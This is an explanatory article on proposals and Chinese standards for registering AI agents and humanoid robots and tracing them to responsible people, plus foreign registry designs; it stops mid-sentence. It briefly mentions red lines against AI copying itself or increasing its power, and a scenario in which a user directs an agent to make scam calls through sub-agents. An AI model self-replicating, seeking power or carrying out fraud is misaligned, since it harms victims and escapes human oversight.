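# Zhang Ya-Qin's proposal to register AI agents and robots and trace them to a responsible person or company

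## What Zhang Ya-Qin proposed, and where

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants every robot to be linked to a person or company accountable for it. If a robot caused harm, an investigator could then trace it to someone a court can hold responsible. Zhang's known statements of the idea amount to a few lines in a conference summary and a few more in a paper, both from 2024. China has since begun giving digital identities to AI agents, as Cao reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026), and to humanoid robots, as Biometric Update reports in *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*.

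Zhang spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he co-founded and chaired its Asia-Pacific research and development group. According to Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he was then president of the Chinese search company Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019, where the divisions he oversaw included autonomous driving. He is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). In October 2023 he started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Leading scientists sign joint statements at these meetings.

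### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Some agents work only through software tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Others are robots that plan their own work. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that others can sue and hold liable. An agent's principal is the legal person it acts for. If a shopkeeper has an agent order stock, the shopkeeper is the principal.

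Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that if an AI-powered robot dog injures a passer-by, its owner may face civil liability under current law, especially if the owner was controlling it at the time. That helps the passer-by only if somebody can identify the owner. A registry is meant to make that possible. It is a record, held by a government or another trusted body, that links an agent's identifier to its principal.

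### March 2024: a "mapping and registration mechanism"

Zhang presented the earliest known version of the proposal on 24 March 2024, on a panel about AI development and governance at the China Development Forum in Beijing. The Development Research Center of the State Council, a government think tank, hosts this annual conference, which the organisers describe as a platform that serves the central government's decision-making. The main record of the talk, the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) ("Symposium on AI development and governance"), is a summary by staff writers, so some of the wording may be theirs.

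Zhang made five long-term recommendations:

1. Label digital humans (computer-generated characters, such as virtual presenters) and similar AI-made agents, in the way that publishers label advertisements.
2. Set up a mapping and registration mechanism for robots.
3. Regulate large AI models in grades, according to whether people use them in the physical world, in biological systems or elsewhere.
4. Put more money into research on the risks of large models, with government, scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs all taking part.
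5. Draw red lines for AI development, which countries should uphold together. Zhang pointed to the consensus that the International Dialogues had just reached in Beijing.

In the second recommendation, which is two sentences long, Zhang describes a robot as a subordinate (从属体, roughly "dependent body") that must map to a responsible party (主体), either a person or a company or other legal entity. If something goes wrong with the robot, responsibility can then be traced to that party.

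Zhang's argument depends mostly on his two nouns. Chinese lawyers also use 主体 for a legal subject, meaning someone who can hold rights and duties. Legal scholars in China had debated for years whether a robot could ever be a legal subject in its own right, and by calling the robot a subordinate, Zhang took the position that it cannot. Under his scheme, someone else is always responsible, however clever the machine is, and the practical problem is identifying that person or company.

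In mathematics, a "mapping" assigns to each member of one set exactly one member of another. In that sense, each robot would have exactly one responsible party, though one company could be responsible for many robots. It is unclear whether Zhang meant the word this strictly. The distinction matters because several companies are usually involved in one robot.

In March 2024 Zhang asked for both mapping, which links each robot to a responsible party, and registration, which records that link where others can look it up. A legislature could create the link without a central record, for instance by making the owner always responsible, but investigators would then have to work out ownership from serial numbers and sales receipts.

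Outsiders can't easily judge how much weight to give a few lines at a forum. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, prominent scientists in China have considerable room to comment where the top leadership has not yet settled on a view, and their ideas help to frame later policy. Zhang had an influential audience, but that is not evidence that any official acted on his advice.

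### Labelling and mapping do different jobs

Zhang's first two recommendations are easy to treat as one, as he later did himself. A label on a digital human shows viewers that the presenter selling face cream on a live stream is not a real person, but it need not indicate who runs the stream. The same is true of advertising, which Zhang used as a comparison. A reader who sees the word "advertisement" knows what kind of text it is but may not know who paid for it.

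By contrast, nobody mistakes a delivery robot for a human being, so a label reading "robot" adds nothing. The pedestrian with the broken ankle needs to know who is responsible for the robot. Mapping helps an investigator find that out after harm has happened, whereas labelling protects people from being deceived when they look at something.

In March 2024 Zhang proposed that digital humans and similar agents, which exist only on screens, carry labels, and that robots have a responsible party. The summary uses the Chinese word for agent (智能体) only in the labelling recommendation, and the recommendation on mapping refers only to robots.

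### June 2024: "ID entity mapping"

Less than three months later, Zhang (2024) again set out five recommendations in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), dated 6 June 2024. Their contents differed from those of the earlier five.

| | Forum, 24 March 2024 | Paper, 6 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels for digital humans and similar agents | Graded system for large models, with limits on use and evaluations |
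| 2 | Mapping and registration of robots | ID entity mapping, now including the labels |
| 3 | Graded regulation of large models | At least 10% of large-model investment for risk research |
| 4 | More investment in risk research | Red lines |
| 5 | Red lines, which countries should uphold together | International communication, cooperation and coordination |

Some of the other proposals became more specific. Companies, national foundations and research institutes should spend at least 10% of what they invest in large models on studying AI risk. The red lines were now defined: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should improperly increase its own power and influence. The graded system would set strict safety standards for high-risk uses such as medicine and driving.

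The item on robots changed less obviously. Zhang merged labelling and mapping under a new name, ID entity mapping (ID 实体映射), and gave the merged item two purposes, to trace the responsible party and to keep information truthful. It has two sub-points. The first repeats the March wording on labels for digital humans and adds that labels help users recognise AI-generated content. The second, headed "physical + biological subordinate agents", repeats the March sentence about robots word for word.

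So the extension from robots to "physical + biological" agents is based on a heading. Zhang did not explain what a biological subordinate agent is. Elsewhere in the paper, he uses "biological intelligence" for large models that people connect to the human body, the brain or other living things, and gives medical robots as one example. A surgical robot fits the scheme easily, but a brain implant is harder to fit because the "subordinate" would be partly inside the person who might be held responsible for it.

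The June version also omits the word for registration (注册). Perhaps Zhang was only being brief and assumed that an "ID" has to be recorded somewhere. But the June paper calls for identifiers and a responsible party without explicitly calling for a registry.

### Does it cover agents that are only software?

As worded in 2024, mapping does not cover software agents. Zhang is unlikely to have overlooked them, since his June paper describes agents that plan tasks, write code and use tools, and lists this "autonomous intelligence" among the developments that need better control once deployed at scale. Yet he required a responsible party only for physical and biological agents. For digital humans, which are also software, he still prescribed a label, although one could argue that mapping covers them too because they now appear under the shared heading "ID entity mapping".

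On 19 November 2025, Zhang gave a speech to young leaders in Beijing. The Center for China and Globalization, a think tank, published excerpts under the title *未来,每个人、每个设备都将拥有智能体* ("In the future, every person and every device will have an agent"). In them, he predicted an "internet of agents" in which all these agents interact and work together, and called for "specific and very prompt measures" against the risks. The excerpts do not include a registration proposal, but they are only highlights, and Zhang may have said more in the full speech.

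The closest Zhang came to extending the proposal was at the Boao Forum for Asia, another large annual conference, on 25 March 2026. The headline of GMT8 Press' *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026) attributes to him the view that all "intelligent entities" must correspond to clear responsible entities. "Intelligent entity" is a literal translation of 智能体, the usual Chinese word for an AI agent. In the article itself, Zhang describes the explosive growth of consumer agents, most of which are presumably software. If the headline is accurate, he had extended his demand for a responsible party from robots to every agent.

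This evidence is thin because it is only a headline on a translated wire story. The article does not quote or explain the demand, and no fuller report of the remark has turned up. The demand also covers only half of the March 2024 mechanism, since requiring someone to be responsible for every agent does not require anyone to register it. Zhang is not known to have called for the registration of purely software agents.

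A few weeks after Boao, Zhang joined the fifth of the International Dialogues, in London. The participants' statement appears in the Institute for AI Industry Research's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing large-scale harm to society from AI-driven attacks"). It recommends that developers control access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, for example by verifying who their users are. This would check people before any harm is done, but it would not let a stranger trace an agent already at work back to its principal. The statement warns that capable agents add to the speed and scale of misuse, but it does not recommend registering them.

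### Zhang's reasons

At the forum in 2024, Zhang forecast three kinds of risk over the following five years as large AI models spread through the economy. The first is false information. The second is hallucination, in which models produce confident errors. He expected this problem to grow in scale as the technology moved from text into machines and living things. The third arises when people connect large models to the economy, the financial system, the military and the power grid.

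The middle item best supports mapping. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong sentence, but the same error in a robot is a movement that could hit someone. Zhang's timetable also supports mapping. In the June paper he expected AI to match people at handling information within five years, at acting in the physical world within ten and in biology within twenty. By November 2025 he estimated three to five years for driverless cars and about ten for humanoid robots. A government that accepted this forecast would have some years to build a record of robots before they became common.

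His work on driverless cars may also explain why the idea seemed workable to him. In the November speech he called a self-driving car "a special robot" and described a fleet of more than 1,500 cars in Wuhan, which grew out of a programme he had started at Baidu. It is fairly clear whose robots those are because one company runs the fleet, but most robots and agents will not be part of fleets like that.

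The proposal fits his third risk badly, because a duty to map robots would leave out models that trade shares or balance a power grid, which have no body. Zhang (2025) gave what is probably his best argument for covering software agents in *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seizing the great opportunity of AI"), an editorial for the journal *Science and Technology Review* in late 2025. He wrote that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every seven months. As agents spread, their behaviour would become hard to predict and could set off chain reactions, and regulation was falling behind. He asked for more global cooperation and better governance mechanisms, but did not mention mapping or registration.

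### What Zhang left open

Zhang made the proposal in a few lines and did not offer it as a statute. Anyone turning it into a working system would have to decide at least the following.

- Who keeps the registry. It could be a ministry, an industry body or the manufacturers themselves. Zhang also did not indicate who may look things up in it: the police and the courts, or anyone a robot has bumped into. His June paper calls for international standards in AI governance, but he did not connect them with mapping, so a robot that crosses a border is another open case.
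- Who the responsible party is. "A person or a company" settles what kind of party it must be and leaves open which one. The maker, the operator and the owner are all candidates, and Chen, Yuan and Li (2026), in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, a law firm's guide to robots and data, add the model company, the cloud platform and the firm that installs the system.
- Whether the party on record has to pay. The Chinese word 责任 covers both responsibility in a loose sense and liability in law. Registration might make a company liable for whatever its robot does, or it might only tell the injured person whom to ask first.
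- Which agents must register. A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless lorry are both robots. Zhang's graded system for large models could supply a threshold, but he did not link the two. Nor did he specify what receives the identifier: each machine, each product line or the model that runs them.
- What happens to those who do not register. Zhang mentioned no fine and no ban on sale or use. The omission is awkward, because the owner of an unregistered robot is the person an investigator will have most trouble finding.

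## China's identity codes for AI agents and humanoid robots

In 2026 Chinese authorities began to answer some of the questions Zhang had left open, including who issues the identifier and what goes into the record. One of their schemes gives identity codes to AI agents, most of them software, and the other gives codes to humanoid robots. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is involved in both, but the codes differ in format and in how binding they are.

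### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its industry ministry jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the document as part of the "AI plus" drive to spread AI through the economy. Such opinions guide officials and companies but are not statutes, and detailed rules tend to come later.

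The agencies want to "explore" platforms for registering agents, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Such a platform would manage agents' digital identities, list what each agent can do and let others search for it. It would also let people look up an agent's developer, deployment, protocols and compliance certificates. The word "explore" does not require anyone to build a platform or any developer to join one.

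The agencies mention developers here but not principals. The developer of the shopkeeper's stock-ordering agent is probably a software company the shopkeeper has never met. A supplier with a complaint about a strange order could look up that company, but would still have to ask it whose order it was.

Elsewhere in the Opinions, the agencies sort agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on self-assessment, information reporting and industry self-discipline. Geopolitechs expects agents for medical diagnosis, financial risk control and court work to face the stricter rules. The agencies come closer than Zhang did to linking registration with risk levels, although filing an agent with a regulator is not the same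 as giving it an identity code.

### Seven standards for connecting agents

The technical detail came seven weeks later. On 26 June 2026 the national standards agency released a series called *Artificial intelligence – Agent interconnection*, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), more than 70 companies helped to write it. The ministry's main complaint is that agents from different vendors have no common way to identify, find or work with one another, which makes connecting them expensive. The seven parts cover:

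1. the general architecture;
2. the identity code, including how to compose, assign and manage it;
3. identity management, meaning registration, accounts, credentials and authentication;
4. the description of what an agent can do;
5. discovery, or how one agent finds another that suits a task;
6. interaction between agents, in pairs or in groups;
7. the use of outside tools.

Only the second and third parts deal with Zhang's subject. The other five cover how agents work together, and even the identity code is partly meant to help agents trust each other enough to do business. Traceability is also a stated aim. At the press conference, the agency's Zhu Meina listed weak traceability and identity management among the problems the series should fix, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*.

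### How an agent gets a code and loses it

In the ministry's outline of the process, someone applies to register an agent with a registration service provider, which verifies the agent and opens an account for it. The provider then gives the agent a unique code and issues credentials. A credential is a digital object, such as a certificate, that lets the agent prove the code it presents is its own. Without one, any program could present another agent's code as its own.

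Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact, and their credentials determine what each may do. The registration provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke an identity. Suspension is useful if an agent misbehaves and nobody yet knows why, because the provider can restore the identity once the owner has fixed the fault.

The ministry's account does not list the fields of the code. The closest public description is a draft from four researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*, set out an "Agent Identity Code" that may contain:

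- the registration centre that issued it;
- the agent's provider;
- serial numbers for the agent and for the particular instance of it;
- a check code, which exposes typing errors.

The draft has nearly the same five "domains" as the national standard, GB/Z 185, so the two are probably related, but the draft is not the standard's text and the final code may differ. In the draft, the provider creates and usually operates the agent. The user, a person or organisation who starts tasks and receives the results, is in a separate domain and has no field in the code. An investigator could therefore trace the code to the provider, but would need the provider's customer records to identify the user.

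The serial number for an instance could narrow that gap if a software company gave each customer's copy its own code, because the company could then match each code to a customer in its files. If it registered the product only once, thousands of shopkeepers would share a code. The ministry's rule of one code per agent doesn't settle which approach applies, because it doesn't define what counts as one agent.

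### A working example

The cloud company Alibaba Cloud and the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the .cn domain, run a service for registering AI agents. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) ("Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC launch China's first trust infrastructure platform for agents") reported its launch in October. Alibaba Cloud gives each agent a name based on an internet domain and does not describe that name as a GB/Z 185 code, so this looks like a parallel scheme.

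Registration starts with the person or organisation behind the agent. As Alibaba Cloud's *Register your first agent* explains, a registrant supplies a name together with the type, number and image of an identity document, and waits for a manual review. Nobody can register an agent without an approved registrant. The remaining steps are in Alibaba Cloud's *My agents*:

1. The registrant enters the agent's name, version, abilities and internet address, which must be on a domain that the registrant controls.
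2. The registrant proves that control by adding a short text record to the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn website names into network addresses.
3. CNNIC reviews the application and issues an identity certificate. The registrant's name is one of its fields.
4. CNNIC enters the registration in a log designed so that nobody can quietly alter it.
5. The registrant adds more DNS records, which announce the agent and point to its log entry, and the agent becomes active.

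Another program can look up an agent by querying the DNS for these records. When the two connect, the program can check the agent's certificate and, in principle, read the registrant's name from it. If the service revokes an agent, it cancels the certificate and clears the DNS records, and the agent cannot return to active status.

This scheme is closer to Zhang's mapping than the university draft in one respect, because a reviewer has checked the registrant's identity. But the registrant is whoever controls the domain, which may again be a software company with many customers. The scheme also requires a public internet address, so it would not cover an agent that runs on somebody's laptop and only browses other people's websites.

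### No agent is legally required to have a code

None of the documents behind the agent codes makes them mandatory. The Opinions only encourage registration platforms, and the label GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, which companies may follow or ignore. Cao cites a state television report that the series aims to create a unified identity framework for "all AI agents", but that aim does not oblige anyone to use the codes.

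According to SESEC, which follows Chinese standards on behalf of European industry, the standards agency plans to make the identity code standards mandatory once pilot users have tested them and sent in enough feedback. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a compliant code, but it gives no date for the change.

Take-up has been small so far. At a ceremony in Beijing in July, the organisers issued the first codes, just over 2,000, to agents in key industries, according to 第一财经's *给"AI"发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) ("Issuing identity cards to AI"), which cites state television. Wang Xiaoyun, chief engineer of the operator China Mobile, expects networks eventually to connect hundreds of billions of things, including agents, models and data.

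Wang was speaking at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where on 4 November the organisers of a forum released an "agent identity registration and resolution platform". Resolution means finding the record behind a code. Cui (2026), in *智能互联网让智能体既"连得通"又"信得过"* ("An intelligent internet that agents can both connect to and trust"), reports that the platform is for identity coding, trusted communication and resolution across domains, but does not name its operator. Resolution across domains matters because China already has more than one registry, and without a shared look-up service an investigator with a code would first have to work out which registry had issued it. Li's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026) ("The academy's agent identifier and identity network opens to the public") reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute,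 had opened its own agent identity network for trial use a month before the platform's release.

It is too early to tell whether the shared service works. Ao Li, a vice-president of the academy, said in November that connections between agents from different companies and platforms were still in technical validation, and that an organisation with public credibility should manage identities. His remarks are in Cui's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) ("A self-discipline pact for secure connections between agents"), an article about a pact that the academy, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others launched at Wuzhen. Its signatories promise to develop registration and resolution, among other things, but the pact is voluntary.

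Even with a complete registry, it can be hard to decide who is responsible for what an agent does, because an agent keeps learning after its release and can call on other agents. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, raised this problem at the forum. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent asks a second agent to compare prices and a third to pay. Codes let an investigator identify all three providers, but finding out which agent made a mistake also requires a record of what each one did. Wu recommends auditing agents' behaviour while they run, and the standards agency intends to bring forward standards for such audits.

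### The humanoid robot code

The robot scheme has stricter rules and a narrower scope. A standardisation committee under the industry ministry led the building of a management platform for humanoid robots and issued a standard to go with it, according to Zhou (2026), in *人形机器人拥有"身份证" 行业探索全生命周期管理* ("Humanoid robots get 'identity cards'"). Each complete robot must have a unique code of 29 characters that stays the same from the factory to the scrapyard. The state broadcaster's English-language channel, CGTN, gives the four parts:

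| Characters | What they encode |
|---|---|
| 2 | Country |
| 4 | Company that made the robot |
| 6 | Product model |
| 17 | Serial number of the individual robot |

By early June 2026, more than 28,000 robots had codes, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies. Unitree, one of the best-known manufacturers, had connected all of its machines to the platform. The total number of coded robots is large for such a young industry, given that about 17,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Biometric Update. Robots are much easier to number than software agents because each one leaves a factory once and cannot be copied like software.

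Every humanoid sold or used in China must also have an entry in a product information system. CGTN summarizes the rule as "no code, no market access". The standard also covers repair, recalls and recycling. A repair firm that replaces a key part needs permission, and must link the code to the robot again and repeat the tests. Manufacturers must recall robots if they find a common defect. Before recycling a robot, its handlers should wipe the stored data and remove all "bindings", and nobody may refurbish and sell a scrapped robot.

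The ban on sale is a sanction that Zhang's proposal lacked, and it puts the burden on manufacturers and dealers, who are few and easy to find. It is less clear how firmly the authorities enforce the ban, since neither CGTN nor Zhou names a penalty or the law that would impose one. Zhou also reports that more than 30 leading manufacturers and a group of cities signed agreements to promote the scheme, and describes large-scale adoption as work still to be done. Such agreements would probably not be needed if the scheme were a fully enforced legal duty.

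### The maker is on record, but the owner may not be

An investigator can use a humanoid robot's code to identify the manufacturer, the model and the individual machine, but the code has no field for the owner or operator.

The platform holds more than the code, so the owner's name could in principle be elsewhere in the record. But the extra data Biometric Update lists describe the machine: maintenance logs, the settings in which people use it, and live readings such as joint wear and battery status. Ticong (2026), in *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears*, adds that a later owner could read a robot's service history before putting it back to work. The history therefore stays with the robot when its owner changes, but Ticong does not mention any duty to enter the new owner's name.

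There are two weak signs that users appear somewhere in the records. The guidelines apply to users as well as to manufacturers and sellers, and the "bindings" that handlers must remove before recycling could include a user's account, though they could equally be links to parts or software. The published evidence shows that the record identifies the maker and the model, but it doesn't show that the record identifies the current owner.

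Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standardisation committee, said that without reliable data from the time of an accident, it is hard to tell whether the user mishandled the robot or the robot was defective. The platform's logs could settle that question, and the code already identifies the manufacturer if they point to a defect. But if they point to the user, the injured person still needs to find out who that is. This may be easy when a robot falls on somebody in a shopping centre, because the centre will know who operates it. It is harder when the robot has been through two private sales, since the manufacturer's records may identify only the first buyer.

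The humanoid code works like a car's chassis number, which identifies the vehicle and its maker. A number plate, by contrast, leads through a register to the person who keeps the car. Aircraft registers also list owners, so the comparison with aircraft tail numbers that Biometric Update quotes overstates what the code can trace.

The scheme links every coded robot to a company. This is enough to identify the responsible party if Zhang meant the manufacturer, but not if he meant the owner or operator. The scheme also covers only humanoids, whereas Zhang wrote of robots in general, so a robot dog or a wheeled delivery robot would have no code.

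The agent codes go beyond Zhang's wording by covering purely software agents, for which he had called for at most a label in 2024. At least in the CNNIC service, they also record a verified person or organisation. But registration is optional, so people and organisations with the most to hide can avoid it.

### No evidence that Zhang influenced either scheme

No known source shows that Zhang influenced the Opinions, the agent standards or the robot code. In the Opinions, the three agencies say their work stems from the State Council's "AI plus" policy. The industry ministry justifies the agent standards by saying that incompatible products are costly to connect. The robot committee cites safety, unclear responsibility and manufacturers' conflicting numbering systems as reasons for the robot code.

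The closest connection between Zhang and the two schemes is his university, Tsinghua. Ma, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* ("Eight national standards on agent interconnection released", though the official list has seven), lists it among the organisations that drafted the series, alongside Huawei and the software company Inspur. But Ma mentions neither Zhang nor his institute, and Tsinghua employs thousands of researchers, so its role does not show that Zhang influenced the standards. The resemblance between his proposal and the two schemes does not show influence either, because governments used serial numbers and registers to trace cars and aircraft long before he suggested something similar for robots.

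## Registry designs proposed outside the Chinese system

Zhang did not settle who would keep the record, who could read it or why an owner would register. Four designs published between 2024 and 2026 answer some of these questions, mainly for software agents, but none is in general use. Two come from separate groups of AI governance researchers, one from an American scholar, and one from engineers in Shenzhen and Singapore, who published theirs before China issued its first identity codes.

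### An identifier for each session

China's rule of one code per agent does not define what counts as one agent. Two years earlier, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each "instance" of a system, which for a chatbot is roughly one user's chat session. They chose this unit because copies of one product can behave differently, and one may be following a criminal's instructions while the rest work normally.

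An ID in this scheme consists of an identifier and some attached information. The identifier is a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The authors would start by attaching:

- the system card, a document in which the developer describes the system and its test results;
- a database of past incidents involving the system;
- links to any instance that created this one, and to any that it created.

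The company that runs the system for its users (the deployer) would issue the IDs and keep the records. There would be no central registry, so an investigator would go to OpenAI about one agent and to Anthropic about another.

Chan and colleagues show how the links could help in a case of telephone fraud. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents, some of them at other deployers. The phone company asks each sub-agent for its ID before connecting it and stores the ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police take those IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links up to the original agent and its user. But Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find the user through internet addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time.

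The phone company cannot learn who the user is from the identifier alone. This design would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure, and even then perhaps only the government should see it. The deployer may hold a private file that matches instances to accounts. Tracing depends on that file, but hackers or an overreaching government could also misuse it.

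IDs also need protection, because someone could alter one in transit, forge one in a deployer's name or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and standards for binding data to a particular output offer some defence. The paper still advises investigators not to rely on an ID alone, because a stolen one could point to an innocent user.

Users and deployers may see little reason to provide IDs, so the paper suggests that the businesses agents rely on could ask for them. A bank could ask for an ID before a large transfer, and a government could require banks to ask. Businesses could also take the milder step of slowing down agents without an ID. The paper compares this approach to the spread of HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

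In 2024 they recommended only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services. They also left a large gap, because an agent that someone runs on their own computer has no deployer to issue its ID. They suggested an automated issuing service for such agents but left the details to later work.

Three of the authors returned to the subject a year later in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper considers the wider set of shared tools that agents need and suggests that links between users and agents could build on existing login systems. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University and one of the paper's senior authors, then helped to design a registry.

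### A different identifier for each shop

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published their design in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. The design came out of a two-day workshop in August with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators.

An agent registers with a third party, which ties it to a legal person. The agent then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which does not reveal the legal person's name. The paper does not define "pairwise", but in existing login standards it means that a user has a separate identifier at each website, so two websites cannot use the identifiers to match their records.

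Suppose a photographer has an agent buy a camera from one online shop and a tripod from another.

1. The photographer registers the agent, and the registry records the photographer as its principal.
2. At the camera shop, the agent presents the identifier K7. The shop asks the registry whether K7 belongs to a registered agent, gets a yes and sells the camera.
3. At the other shop, the same agent presents R2 and buys the tripod. If the shops compare files, the identifiers do not show that they served the same customer, although a shared delivery address would.
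4. The camera shop discovers that the agent paid with a stolen card. It gives K7 to the police, who obtain a court order.
5. The registry, or a neutral party that holds the data for it, gives the police the photographer's name. The tripod shop learns nothing.

Under the paper's design, the sensitive data could be disclosed only through due process of law and only if the agent's actions caused harm. The paper does not specify how much evidence a court should require or which country's court would decide. It is also unclear whether an order about K7 would expose the tripod purchase. The registry could reveal it because its records, unlike the shops', show that K7 and R2 are the same agent.

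Shops could ask for more information before a sale. Each agent has a profile at the registry, with standard fields for its AI models, its provider, the scope of its authority and its principal's identity. The agent may let a shop query some of these fields. A shop selling a tripod might ignore the profile, while a bank might demand most of it before a large transfer. But if many businesses insist on the principal's name, the pseudonym will protect few people. The CNNIC service, by comparison, puts the principal's name in the certificate every agent carries.

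Hadfield and colleagues also want the system to handle agents that people copy, split into versions or merge, whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They want it to track each agent's ancestry and permissions over time but do not work out how.

Registration would be voluntary at first. The authors expect companies to begin with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body. The pressure to register would come from businesses that refuse to deal with unidentified agents, especially those trying to open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Governments may have a larger role later, since Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, includes registration regimes for agents among the legal frameworks needed for AI.

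Estonia's government is planning to give AI agents official digital identities. According to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), the plan announced in June would extend the country's existing systems for identity and delegated authority to agents that act for users. It would not make agents legal persons.

### Registration as a kind of incorporation

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, begins with what a court needs. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, argues that the law depends on several conditions that are missing when an agent acts. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent orders 5,000 crates of milk instead of 50, and the milk goes off. To settle the dispute, a court needs:

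- an identifiable actor: whose agent placed the order;
- a traceable cause: whether the agent made the mistake or the supplier's website misled it;
- attributable authority: whether the shopkeeper had allowed orders of that size;
- for financial transactions and serious risks, money to pay for the loss and a way to resolve the dispute.

Zhang's mapping would tell the supplier whose agent it was, but it would not help with the rest.

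Werbach's precedents are company registers, codes for securities such as shares and bonds, and business numbering systems, which all let outsiders identify who or what they are dealing with in a complicated market. The Legal Entity Identifier, a global code for organisations, is a similar system. GLEIF, the foundation that manages it, wants agents' identities tied to the code. GLEIF has an obvious interest in this, but it is right that identifying the AI model behind an agent does not reveal which organisation is accountable for the agent.

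From company law Werbach takes the idea that registration can create something new. A birth register records a child who already exists, whereas a company comes into existence when it registers. In the same way, registering an agent would create a new kind of legal object, with rules that depend on the risk. There would be three tiers:

| Tier | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier, which makes the agent visible to the legal system |
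| Standard | A legal object with defined attributes, and legal protections as a reward for registering |
| Full | A surety bond, which guarantees payment if the responsible party fails to pay, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read |

The registry would run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can rewrite it.

The main incentive in Werbach's proposal is limited liability. If an owner puts $20,000 into an agent's business and the agent causes $100,000 of damage, the owner loses at most the $20,000, and the victim bears the remaining $80,000 unless a bond or an insurer covers it. A court could remove the limit if the owner abused it, which lawyers call piercing the veil.

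An injured person might therefore find the owner more easily but recover less from them. Werbach hopes insurance will cover the shortfall, because a registry would give insurers the information they need to offer cover. He expects the system to sustain itself without government mandates, but it would need a change in the law, since a private registry cannot limit what strangers may claim in court. The bond is compulsory only at the full tier. If the limit applies from the standard tier, as seems likely, some victims would have a limited claim against the owner and no bond to claim on. The work is in progress, according to *Kevin Werbach CV 2026*, and Werbach's outline does not specify who could look up a principal.

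A related proposal in *How to Count AIs* relies on an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It might technically satisfy Zhang's proposal, which lets a company be the responsible party, even though an AI would make the company's decisions. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's congress is considering a bill for such companies and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. They warn that legal personhood could let people evade liability by shifting it onto an agent.

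### Tying an agent to a face and a program

Many agent credentials depend on a secret key, and a thief who copies the key can run other software under the agent's name. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, try to prevent this by making the program part of the agent's identity. Like Zhang Ya-Qin, they would bind each agent to a responsible person or organisation. They argue that this is the only practical model today because AI has no legal status of its own.

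Their system uses two cryptographic tools, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it.

To register an agent, a user first passes an identity check with an approved institution. The user's software then proves to a blockchain that the check took place, without revealing the user's name, and opens an account there. Next, the software computes the agent's identifier from a hash of the agent's program, a hash of its configuration file, the user's account identifier and a readable name. The configuration file contains a mathematical template of the user's face.

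When the agent deals with a merchant, it has to prove three things:

1. **The right person is operating it.** A camera photographs the operator, and a neural network turns the picture into a list of 128 numbers, *v*. The software compares it with the stored list, *w*, and accepts the operator if (*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖) ≥ τ. The left side is a similarity score, which is close to 1 when the faces match, and τ is the minimum score.
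2. **The configuration is unchanged.** Its fingerprint must match the one on the blockchain.
3. **The registered program did the work.** At each turn, the proof covers the program's own steps and shows that outside data, such as an AI model's reply, came from the named server. It also checks the previous proof, so nobody can skip or reorder a turn.

The merchant then checks the final proof, together with a permission signed by the user, which might set a spending limit.

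Lin and colleagues tested a prototype over three turns on an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip:

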